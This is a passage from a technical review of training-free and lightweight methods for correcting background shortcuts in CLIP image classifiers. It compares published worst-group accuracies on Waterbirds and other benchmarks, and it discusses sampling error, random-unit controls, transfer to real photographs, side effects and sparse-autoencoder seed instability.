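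This evidence is weaker than it looks because Zawish and Davy chose which patches counted as the object based on where they expected the shortcut to be. When they expected it in the background, they took the cluster *less* similar to the prompt as the object, which makes a positive value almost inevitable. When they expected it to be part of the object, they took the more similar cluster instead. The sign may therefore mostly reflect what they already believed about each dataset.

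### Results within the same paper

Yalavarthi and colleagues compare DIAL, which projects sparse-autoencoder features out of the image embedding, with several of these methods. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| | Waterbirds, ViT-B/32 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 | FMOW | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 41.4% | 31.9% | 73.4% | 18.1% | 42.2% |
| Ideal Words | 60.3% | 64.2% | 76.7% | 11.1% | 41.4% |
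| Ortho-Cali | 55.0% | 58.6% | 77.7% | 19.5% | 21.4% |
| RoboShot | 54.4% | 45.2% | 82.6% | 10.9% | 53.3% |
| TIE* (predicted labels) | 61.2% | 61.6% | 84.6% | 19.8% | 61.1% |
| TIE (true labels) | 71.4% | 78.8% | 84.6% | 20.2% | 65.9% |
| DIAL | 52.8% | 68.7% | 85.2% | 19.9% | 68.4% |

TIE beats DIAL by 10.1 points on Waterbirds with ViT-L/14 when it uses the correct background label for each image. With predicted labels, it is 7.1 points behind DIAL.

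On ViT-B/32, DIAL does worse than every alternative in the table. Ideal Words beats it by 7.5 points using only a few extra prompts. On ViT-L/14, DIAL has better worst-group accuracy than Ideal Words but lower average accuracy (82.6% against 87.7%).

Neither DIAL nor TIE* had lower worst-group accuracy than the unedited model on any of these datasets, though TIE* was usually a little less accurate than DIAL. Ideal Words lowered worst-group accuracy on FMOW and slightly on ISIC, RoboShot lowered it on FMOW, and Ortho-Cali halved it on ISIC.

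Yeo and colleagues compare Locate-Then-Correct (LTC), which ablates some attention heads and strengthens others, with two of the same methods on Waterbirds.

| Worst-group accuracy | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 49.7% | 44.5% | 50.3% |
| RoboShot | 57.5% | 70.5% | 60.7% |
| Ortho-Cali | 68.1% | 73.3% | 18.1% |
| LTC | 73.3% | 74.6% | 71.3% |

LTC's lead over the better alternative is 5.2 points on ViT-B/16, 1.3 on ViT-L/14 and 10.6 on ViT-H/14. The lead on ViT-L/14 is smaller than the variation between sets of GPT-4o phrases, although LTC's average accuracy there is 5.5 points higher than Ortho-Cali's. On ViT-H/14, Ortho-Cali's average accuracy was only 41.9%, below the 78% that always answering "landbird" would give. This suggests that the projection shifted the threshold between the classes, a shift that better prompts might have corrected.

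Results on the other two benchmarks were mixed. RoboShot and Ortho-Cali lowered accuracy on the hard images of CounterAnimal for all three backbones, by up to 6.1 points, while LTC raised it slightly. On GenderBias-VL, Ortho-Cali left a smaller average gap between men and women than LTC did for the two larger backbones (9.2 points against 9.8, and 9.4 against 10.1).

The LTC paper's abstract claims an improvement of over 50%. Even as a relative gain, this fits only one of these Waterbirds comparisons, the one with Ortho-Cali on ViT-H/14. In the others, LTC's relative gain over RoboShot and Ortho-Cali ranges from 2% to 27%. The abstract's figure may come from a comparison with unedited CLIP, where LTC's relative gain is 47%, 68% and 42% on the three backbones, or 52% on average.

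### The same method with different scores

The results for any one alternative depend heavily on who ran it. All the figures below are worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds with ViT-L/14.

| Tested by | Unedited | RoboShot | Ortho-Cali | TIE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adila and colleagues | 27.3% | 45.2% | – | – |
| *SAGE* | 27.6% | 48.1% | – | 39.1% |
| Yalavarthi and colleagues | 31.9% | 45.2% | 58.6% | 61.6% |
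| Yeo and colleagues | 44.5% | 70.5% | 73.3% | – |
| Wu and Cai | 45.3% | – | 68.8% | – |

RoboShot's scores differ by 25 points between papers. It scores 9 points higher than TIE* in one paper and 16 points lower in another. Differences in the language model's wording probably explain only part of this, because when Yeo and colleagues ran RoboShot with three sets of phrases, its accuracy on this backbone averaged 68.8%, with a standard deviation of 4.2 points. The class prompts and the checkpoint also differ between papers.

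Comparisons within one paper aren't always on equal terms either. Yalavarthi and colleagues say they evaluated all the baselines with the same prompts. But on Waterbirds and CelebA, all eight of their worst-group figures for RoboShot and GroupPrompt, which names the backgrounds in the prompts, match those that Adila and colleagues published. The four figures for unedited CLIP all differ from the earlier ones, in one case by 13 points. Most likely, the RoboShot and GroupPrompt rows reuse the earlier results or setup, while the unedited model was given different prompts. If so, one can't calculate RoboShot's gain from that table.

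### Training a small classifier instead

A user with labelled images can train a classifier on CLIP's embeddings instead of editing CLIP. Yeo and colleagues tried several ways of doing this on Waterbirds.

| Worst-group accuracy | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTC, no training | 73.3% | 74.6% | 71.3% |
| Ordinary probe | 35.2% | 62.5% | 56.2% |
| JTT | 72.3% | 81.6% | 85.7% |
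| Contrastive adapter | 83.2% | 83.7% | 87.5% |
| JTT with LTC | 86.4% | 89.6% | 89.1% |

The ordinary probe is a small two-layer network trained with equal weight on every image. On ViT-B/16, it did worse than zero-shot CLIP because it learned the shortcut in the training set. The problem is worse on CelebA, where Wu and Cai report a worst-group accuracy of 36.7% for an adapter trained in the ordinary way, compared with 72.8% for zero-shot CLIP.

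JTT (Just Train Twice) normally trains one model to find the difficult images, then trains another that gives them more weight. Yeo and colleagues skipped the first round and instead used CLIP's predictions to find images with mismatched backgrounds, then counted each one 90 or 100 times in training. A contrastive adapter is a small network that changes the embeddings to move images of the same class closer together and images of different classes apart. The adapter beat LTC by 9 to 16 points.

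The best results came from combining training with head editing. Yeo and colleagues trained the JTT classifier on ordinary embeddings, then applied LTC's edit when classifying new images. Worst-group accuracy rose by 14.1 points on ViT-B/16, 8.0 on ViT-L/14 and 3.4 on ViT-H/14, and average accuracy also rose. Head editing therefore adds something this classifier didn't learn. But Yeo and colleagues didn't combine JTT with RoboShot, which also edits the image side, so it's unclear whether the gain depends on choosing particular heads.

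There may also be a cheaper way to improve an ordinary probe. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, start from the observation that linear classifiers prefer directions along which the data vary a lot. Training usually includes a penalty on large weights. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance along direction $j$ and $v_j$ is the classifier's weight after rescaling all directions to equal variance, the penalty is proportional to

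$$\sum_j\frac{v_j^2}{\lambda_j}$$

The penalty for using a direction with variance 9 is therefore a ninth of the penalty for making equal use of a direction with variance 1. Backgrounds tend to produce large differences between images, so the smaller penalty on high-variance directions can favor the shortcut.

Whitening rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. It raised a probe's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points without any background labels. The main image experiments used a ResNet-50, and a DINO vision transformer gave similar results. Neither is a CLIP model, so the size of the gain on CLIP embeddings is unknown. Whitening also assumes that the high-variance features are the spurious ones. It made no significant difference on a text task where the spurious cue was negation words such as "not".

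Methods that train with full group labels reach higher worst-group accuracy. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) lists 91.6% for Group DRO and 92.3% for Deep Feature Reweighting on Waterbirds. Group DRO concentrates training on whichever group currently has the highest loss. Deep Feature Reweighting retrains only the last layer, using data with equal numbers of examples from each group.

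Deep Feature Reweighting can't work if the training data contain no waterbirds on land and no landbirds on water. Zaazou and Thomas pre-trained a model to ignore backgrounds and still reached over 90% in this situation. Training-free methods such as Ideal Words and SITH don't need examples of the rare groups either. SITH uses descriptions to choose directions inside attention heads.

### What each method requires

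| Method | Labels on images | Other requirements | Access to CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | None | Prompt templates | Final embeddings |
| Ideal Words, Ortho-Cali | None | Names of the attributes | Final embeddings |
| RoboShot | None | Language model | Final embeddings |
| TIE | Attribute (predicted in TIE*) | Names of the attributes, training images | Final embeddings |
| SegDebias | None | Name of the object, detection and segmentation models | Gradients through the image encoder |
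| TextSpan | None | General images, a person to read descriptions | Output of each head |
| SITH | None | List of phrases, language model | Weights |
| LTC | Class and attribute (attribute can be predicted) | Language model | Output of each head |
| SAE features inside the encoder | Attribute, plus groups for validation | Trained SAE | Inner activations |
| DIAL | None | Names of the attributes, trained SAE, many images from the task | Final embeddings |
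| Probe with whitening | Class | Training images | Final embeddings |
| JTT, contrastive adapter | Class, plus groups for validation | Training images | Final embeddings |
| Group DRO | Class and group | Training images | Usually all weights |

Researchers don't always count these requirements the same way. Yalavarthi and colleagues list Ortho-Cali as needing no additional data, but Yeo and colleagues calculated its projection from a validation set. Yalavarthi and colleagues also describe DIAL as needing no additional data, but it relies on autoencoders trained on CC3M, which has about three million captioned web images. For the medical datasets, they trained new autoencoders on embeddings from PMC-15M, which has about 15 million image-text pairs.

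The methods also differ in how much they slow down classification. On a data-center GPU, SegDebias takes up to 70 milliseconds per image to adjust the background, plus the time for detection and segmentation. The masking method of Zawish and Davy takes about 1.75 times as long as unedited CLIP, even with a faster segmentation step. SITH changes the weights once, so later images take no extra time to classify.

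The table suggests that training is the better choice for someone who has labels and only one task to solve. A contrastive adapter can get better results than LTC with the same kind of labels, and it doesn't need access to individual heads. LTC may still be the better choice when labels are very scarce, since about 48 mismatched images can be enough to find the heads it edits in the larger models. Yeo and colleagues didn't test adapters with so few.

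A trained classifier also works only for the classes it has learned. A classifier for waterbirds and landbirds can't tell a gull from a tern, whereas CLIP with a few heads edited still accepts any class names.

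## Checking that an edit has fixed the shortcut

Worst-group accuracy can rise after an edit even if CLIP relies on the shortcut as much as before. The rise may come from chance, from tuning on the test images, or from a shift in CLIP's predictions towards one class. An edit can also work on one benchmark but not on ordinary photographs, or damage abilities that the benchmark doesn't measure. Checking for these problems mostly takes more detailed reporting and a few extra runs.

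### Sampling error

A test set is a sample, so accuracy on it differs somewhat from accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images. The standard error is the typical size of this difference. For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ images, it is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Joseph and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 22.43% to 24.61% by switching off SAE features in layer 2. The worst group has 642 test images, so the number of correct answers rose by 14, from 144 to 158. (The counts here and below are calculated from published percentages.) Each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.7 points. If the two accuracies came from separate sets of images, the standard error of their difference would be 2.4 points, which is larger than the 2.2-point gain.

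But both versions of the model classified the same images, and an image that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. A paired test takes this into account by using only the images whose result changed. If the edit corrected $b$ answers and spoiled $c$, the gain and its standard error are

$$d=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \text{SE}(d)=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

McNemar's test compares $b$ with $c$. If the edit had no real effect, each changed answer would be equally likely to change in either direction. With 14 answers corrected and none spoiled, the probability of a result at least this lopsided would be about 0.0001. With 64 corrected and 50 spoiled, it would be about 0.2. The published accuracies are the same in both cases, so they don't show whether the gain is statistically significant. It would be significant at the usual 5% level only if about 45 or fewer answers changed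 in total.

The best strict edit on CelebA raised worst-group accuracy from 77.78% to 81.11%. These percentages imply a group of 180 images and a net gain of six correct answers. If the edit corrected six answers and spoiled none, the probability of a split at least this uneven by chance is 0.03. If it corrected seven and spoiled one, the probability is 0.07, so the same net gain would no longer be significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

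The table gives two standard errors for each gain, in percentage points. The first assumes that the accuracies before and after the edit are independent. The second is for a paired comparison and assumes the most favorable case, in which the edit turned no correct answers into wrong ones.

| Edit | Correct before and after | Gain | SE, independent | SE, paired, none spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
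| SAE features, Waterbirds, strict | 144, 158 of 642 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| SAE features, Waterbirds, relaxed | 144, 235 of 642 | 14.2 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| SAE features, CelebA, strict | 140, 146 of 180 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 1.3 |
| SAE features, CelebA, relaxed | 140, 156 of 180 | 8.9 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| DIAL, COVID-19 | 13, 14 of 29 | 3.4 | 13.1 | 3.4 |

The relaxed edit's gain on Waterbirds is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if the edit had made all 144 previously correct answers wrong and corrected 235 others, the gain would be more than four standard errors. The COVID-19 gain is a single image, which is consistent with the edit having no effect.

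A paired test has to compare the same group before and after the edit. Worst-group accuracy may not do this, because it is the minimum over groups and the edit may change which group is worst, as apparently happened when DIAL+ edited ViT-L/14. Testing each of the four groups separately avoids this problem and also helps detect a shifted threshold.

### Choices made on the test images

These probabilities assume that nobody used the test images to choose the edit. Joseph and colleagues chose their thresholds on validation images, but their main table gives the highest test figure for each layer.

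Under the strict rule, they tested 36 edits on Waterbirds (three SAEs at each of 12 layers). Of these, 29 left worst-group accuracy unchanged, five raised it and two lowered it. The gain of 14 images was the largest. If 36 useless edits each changed accuracy by an independent random amount, the best would on average appear to gain about two standard errors. This selection bias is smaller here because most of the edits changed nothing, but the probabilities above are still too optimistic. Choosing the layer and the SAE on validation images would remove the bias.

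Yeo and colleagues handled this better on GenderBias-VL, where they chose attention heads on one set of occupations and tested the edit on another. But they picked the ten worst occupations from the test set, so their figures for those ten don't benefit from this separation.

Methods described as "label-free" can still depend on labels indirectly. DIAL searches for its settings without class labels, but Yalavarthi and colleagues don't explain how they chose the range of values to search for each dataset. If they adjusted the ranges after seeing worst-group accuracy, labels would have influenced the result, although there is no evidence that this happened.

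DIAL's results also depend on the type of SAE. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds ranged from 41.5% to 68.7% across three types, and a user without labels couldn't use accuracy to choose between them. A stricter test would choose the SAE type and search ranges on CelebA and Waterbirds, then run the method unchanged on a dataset not used to develop it.

### Several random sets from the same layers

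Removing almost any part of a network changes some predictions. Showing that the choice of units matters therefore requires comparing the edit with the removal of several random sets of units.

Evidence for this comes from language models. In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, Alam (2026) audited a method for finding attention heads responsible for social bias. The models answered questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy, and an answer counted as unfair if it picked one of the groups. Alam removed the ten heads the method selected. As a control, Alam instead removed ten random heads, each from the same layer as one of the selected heads, and repeated this ten times per model.

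| Share of unfair answers | Unedited | Selected heads removed | Random sets removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 76.2% | 77.5% | 64.1% to 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 70.8% | 79.5% | 60.3% to 88.6% |

The ranges leave out three random sets that produced too much unusable text. On Qwen, removing the selected heads worked about as well as removing a typical random set. A researcher with only one random set as a control might have concluded that removing the selected heads does harm (if the control scored 64.1%) or greatly reduces bias (if it scored 100%).

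A simple formula shows how many sets are necessary. If $r$ of $k$ random sets do at least as well as the chosen units, the probability of such a good rank by luck is

$$p=\frac{r+1}{k+1}$$

The lowest this probability can be is 0.5 with one random set, 0.17 with five, 0.09 with ten and 0.05 with 19. None of the controls on CLIP's attention heads described so far used more than ten sets. Assuming the random results are normally distributed can give a smaller probability, but calculating it requires their spread. Gentile and colleagues give only the average of their five random runs on Waterbirds. Their chosen directions did 25.5 points better than that average, which is unlikely to be luck, but we can't calculate how unlikely without the spread.

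When Yeo and colleagues edited randomly chosen heads, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell, but the gender gaps for the ten most biased occupations shrank. The second result would look like a successful edit to anyone who didn't know the heads were random.

Random units used as a control should come from the same layers as the chosen ones because units in different layers have very different effects. In ViT-L/14, there is a 58% chance that three heads drawn at random from all 384 include none from the last four layers. Those layers account for nearly all the direct effect of attention on the embedding, so such a control would be too easy to beat.

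Most SAE features are inactive on any given patch, so switching off a random one usually does nothing. Of Joseph and colleagues' 36 random edits on Waterbirds under the strict rule, 34 left worst-group accuracy exactly unchanged. A harder control would use random features about as active as the chosen ones. Control results should also include overall accuracy, because one of the other two edits lowered it from 68.8% to 64.2% with only one fewer correct answer in the worst group.

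Alam also ran a positive control, an edit that should have an effect if the experiment can detect one. The control removed heads selected in the same way, but for fair answers instead of unfair ones. In the main runs, it turned 21 fair answers into unfair ones across the two models and none the other way. The experiment could therefore detect an effect of this size, which makes it more informative that removing the original heads did not reduce bias. An equivalent for CLIP would be to ablate the heads that LTC labels as class heads, which should lower accuracy on both kinds of background.

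Comparing the chosen units with random sets of units can't show what the chosen units respond to. On Qwen, Alam first found a correlation of −0.95 between the heads' bias scores and scores based only on answer length, and four more checks supported length as the explanation. Alam then changed the instructions so that the model gave short or long answers regardless of their content. Among the short answers, length explained only 1% of the variation in the scores, so the explanation was wrong. Background and bird type are likewise correlated in Waterbirds' training images, so only images in which they vary independently can show which one a unit responds to.

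### From composites to ordinary photographs

Yeo and colleagues tested whether the heads they found on Waterbirds also matter for the real photographs in CounterAnimal. The table gives accuracy on the 5,926 images of the hard set.

| | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 54.8% | 66.1% | 72.7% |
| LTC | 55.2% | 66.3% | 73.8% |
| TextSpan | 52.6% | 62.5% | 71.4% |

LTC's gains are about 24, 12 and 65 images. If we treat the two results as independent, the difference between them has a standard error of almost 0.9 points, so the first two gains could easily be due to chance unless a paired test shows otherwise. Removing the heads chosen with TextSpan lowered accuracy by 2.2, 3.6 and 1.3 points.

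Even LTC's small gains may not come from removing a shortcut, because the edit also strengthened features of the animals. With 1,000 possible classes, Yeo and colleagues had to choose which two to contrast in each image. They used the easy images to find the class that CLIP most often confuses with each animal, such as the arctic fox for the polar bear. For each image, they then looked up the pair that matched CLIP's first prediction and amplified the features that separate those two classes. Helping CLIP distinguish classes it often confuses could raise accuracy even if the background had no influence.

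The published figures also don't show whether the gap between easy and hard images shrank. On each of the three backbones, every method's reported gap and hard-image accuracy add up to the same easy-image accuracy, apart from rounding (75.9%, 81.9% and 87.4%). Yeo and colleagues therefore seem to have calculated the gap using the unedited models' accuracy on easy images and the edited models' accuracy on hard ones. If LTC improved both sets equally, the gap stayed the same. Even on the published figures, LTC closed only 2%, 1% and 7% of the gap.

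There are several possible reasons why the Waterbirds result didn't carry over:

- The heads may be specific to the task. Yeo and colleagues argue that their shortcut heads link backgrounds with birds instead of encoding backgrounds in general. If so, there is little reason for these heads to affect a polar bear on grass.
- Backgrounds are more useful in CounterAnimal. Grass is misleading for a polar bear, but it still helps to rule out furniture, kitchen tools and many of the other 1,000 classes. This could explain why removing location heads did harm even on the hard images.
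- The hard photographs may be harder for reasons unrelated to the background, such as an animal that is further away. No edit to background features would close that part of the gap.

These explanations could all be partly true, and the experiment doesn't separate them. But it shows that a large gain on Waterbirds is poor evidence that an edit will help with backgrounds in general. In Waterbirds, CLIP chooses between only two classes, the backgrounds show a few kinds of scenery, and half of the test images have a misleading background by design. An edit tuned to those conditions can raise worst-group accuracy by 30 points without making CLIP noticeably better at recognising animals in unusual places.

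LTC transferred somewhat better from GenderBias-VL to FairFace, at least on ViT-B/16. Corrections to the text embeddings can also fail to transfer. On ViT-H/14, the Ortho-Cali projection fitted on GenderBias-VL raised the skew on FairFace from 13.3 to 17.8.

### What else the edit changes

An edit can damage CLIP without lowering its worst-group accuracy. Random guessing on Waterbirds would score about 50% in all four groups, which is higher than most published worst-group figures for unedited CLIP and leaves no gap between backgrounds. Average accuracy would also be only about 50%, which would reveal the problem. This is one reason to report it alongside worst-group accuracy.

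In Alam's audit, one edit that damaged the model looked like an improvement. Editing one set of selected heads appeared to reduce Llama's rate of unfair answers by 12.7 points, but 31% of the edited model's answers couldn't be classified as fair or unfair, and Alam excluded the result. This kind of damage is harder to see in CLIP. Because CLIP always picks one of the classes it is given, a damaged model will choose the wrong class more often instead of giving unclassifiable answers.

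Editing out a background can also harm tasks in which the background is the answer, such as finding photographs of beaches. Yeo and colleagues' test, in which the edited model names the background instead of the bird, can reveal this harm. Accuracy at choosing between land and water should fall to about 50% if the edit is meant to remove all background information, but should stay the same if the edit is meant to remove only the link between background and bird.

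An edit may have few side effects because it changes little. Gentile and colleagues used SITH to switch off directions related to nudity and violence, then tested image and text searches on ViSU, a dataset that pairs unsafe images and captions with safe counterparts. The goal is to retrieve the safe counterpart even when the query is unsafe. The table shows how often the safe counterpart was in the top ten results.

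| | Safe text query | Safe image query | Unsafe text query | Unsafe image query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 75.1% | 77.0% | 29.3% | 38.9% |
| SITH | 74.5% | 77.3% | 29.5% | 40.4% |
| Safe-CLIP | 69.2% | 73.9% | 46.3% | 62.3% |

SITH barely changed results for safe queries and improved results for unsafe queries by only 0.2 and 1.5 points. Safe-CLIP, which was trained for this purpose from different CLIP weights, did much better on unsafe queries and somewhat worse on safe ones.

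Accuracy on a standard benchmark isn't a very sensitive test for damage from an edit. When Gentile and colleagues rescaled directions in the attention heads by random amounts, accuracy fell by only 0.1 to 0.3 points on flower, aircraft and texture datasets. An edit can therefore barely change these scores and still remove something another task needs. Better tests depend on the removed concept, such as scene recognition after a background edit or reading text in images after a text edit.

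### Training the dictionary again

Edits that use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) depend on the random seed used to train it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations and changed only the seed. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared across seeds. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than SAEs with a sparsity penalty.

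Dictionaries trained on CLIP activations also learn some different features when the random seed changes. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries with three seeds on activations from the second-to-last layer of ViT-B/16. They matched features across runs and called a feature consistent if its average cosine similarity with its matches was above 0.7. About 4,000 of the 12,288 features in an ordinary SAE were consistent. They also show examples of inconsistent features from a TopK SAE whose counterparts in other runs responded to unrelated images.

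Choi and colleagues trace part of the problem to the encoder, which estimates all the feature activations in a single step. Their method, ConSDL, instead solves a separate optimization problem for each activation vector, much as SpLiCE does, but it also learns the dictionary. After choosing the active features, it recalculates their activations without the sparsity penalty, which would otherwise make them too small. It also discourages features that are active together from pointing in nearly the same direction. The number of consistent features rose to about 9,000, but training was slower. They didn't test whether this makes edits more reliable.

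Unstable features may matter less than these counts suggest. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that stable features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and make predictions, while each unstable feature has little effect. Groups of unstable features can also span the same subspace in every run. Suppose one SAE describes part of the background with the directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and another uses $(0.71,0.71)$ and $(0.71,-0.71)$. No feature in the first exactly matches one in the second, but projecting out both features removes the same plane whichever SAE is used. Switching off just one feature would give different results for the two SAEs. This favors projecting out whole subspaces, provided the selection finds all the relevant features.

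The number of relevant features also varies with dictionary size. ConSDL's smaller dictionary had one feature for golden retrievers, while its larger one had six related features for details such as fur, tails and muzzles. An edit that removes a fixed number of features could therefore remove all of a concept with one dictionary but only part of it with another.

Researchers disagree about whether archetypal SAEs make results more consistent between runs. These SAEs keep every direction within the range of the training activations, and their inventors reported much better agreement between runs. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) attributes this to the archetypal runs all starting from the same dictionary. Runs that start from the same dictionary can end with similar ones even if runs from different starting points would not.

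*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that activations often differ between runs even when the dictionaries look fairly stable. Choi and colleagues measured how much of the error came from the encoder, using artificial data with 3,072 known features. An ordinary SAE recovered the directions almost perfectly, but its activations correlated only 0.83 with the true ones. Calculating the activations separately for each example, with the same dictionary, raised the correlation to 0.98.

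A feature can also fail to activate on images that clearly contain its concept. Gentile and colleagues cite earlier findings that a more specific feature can activate in place of a general one. For example, a "harbor" feature might represent both the boats and the water, leaving the "water" feature inactive. The sparsity penalty encourages this because it is lower for one active feature than for two. Switching off "water" would then have no effect on photographs of harbors. Projecting out the "water" direction could still have an effect, since projection doesn't depend on the SAE's activations.

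A direct test of whether the result depends on the SAE's random seed would be to train several SAEs with different seeds, repeat the feature selection and edit with each, and report the spread in each group's accuracy. No such test was reported for the SAE edits on Waterbirds described here. Methods that edit attention heads or their singular vectors avoid this source of variation because they don't need a trained SAE.
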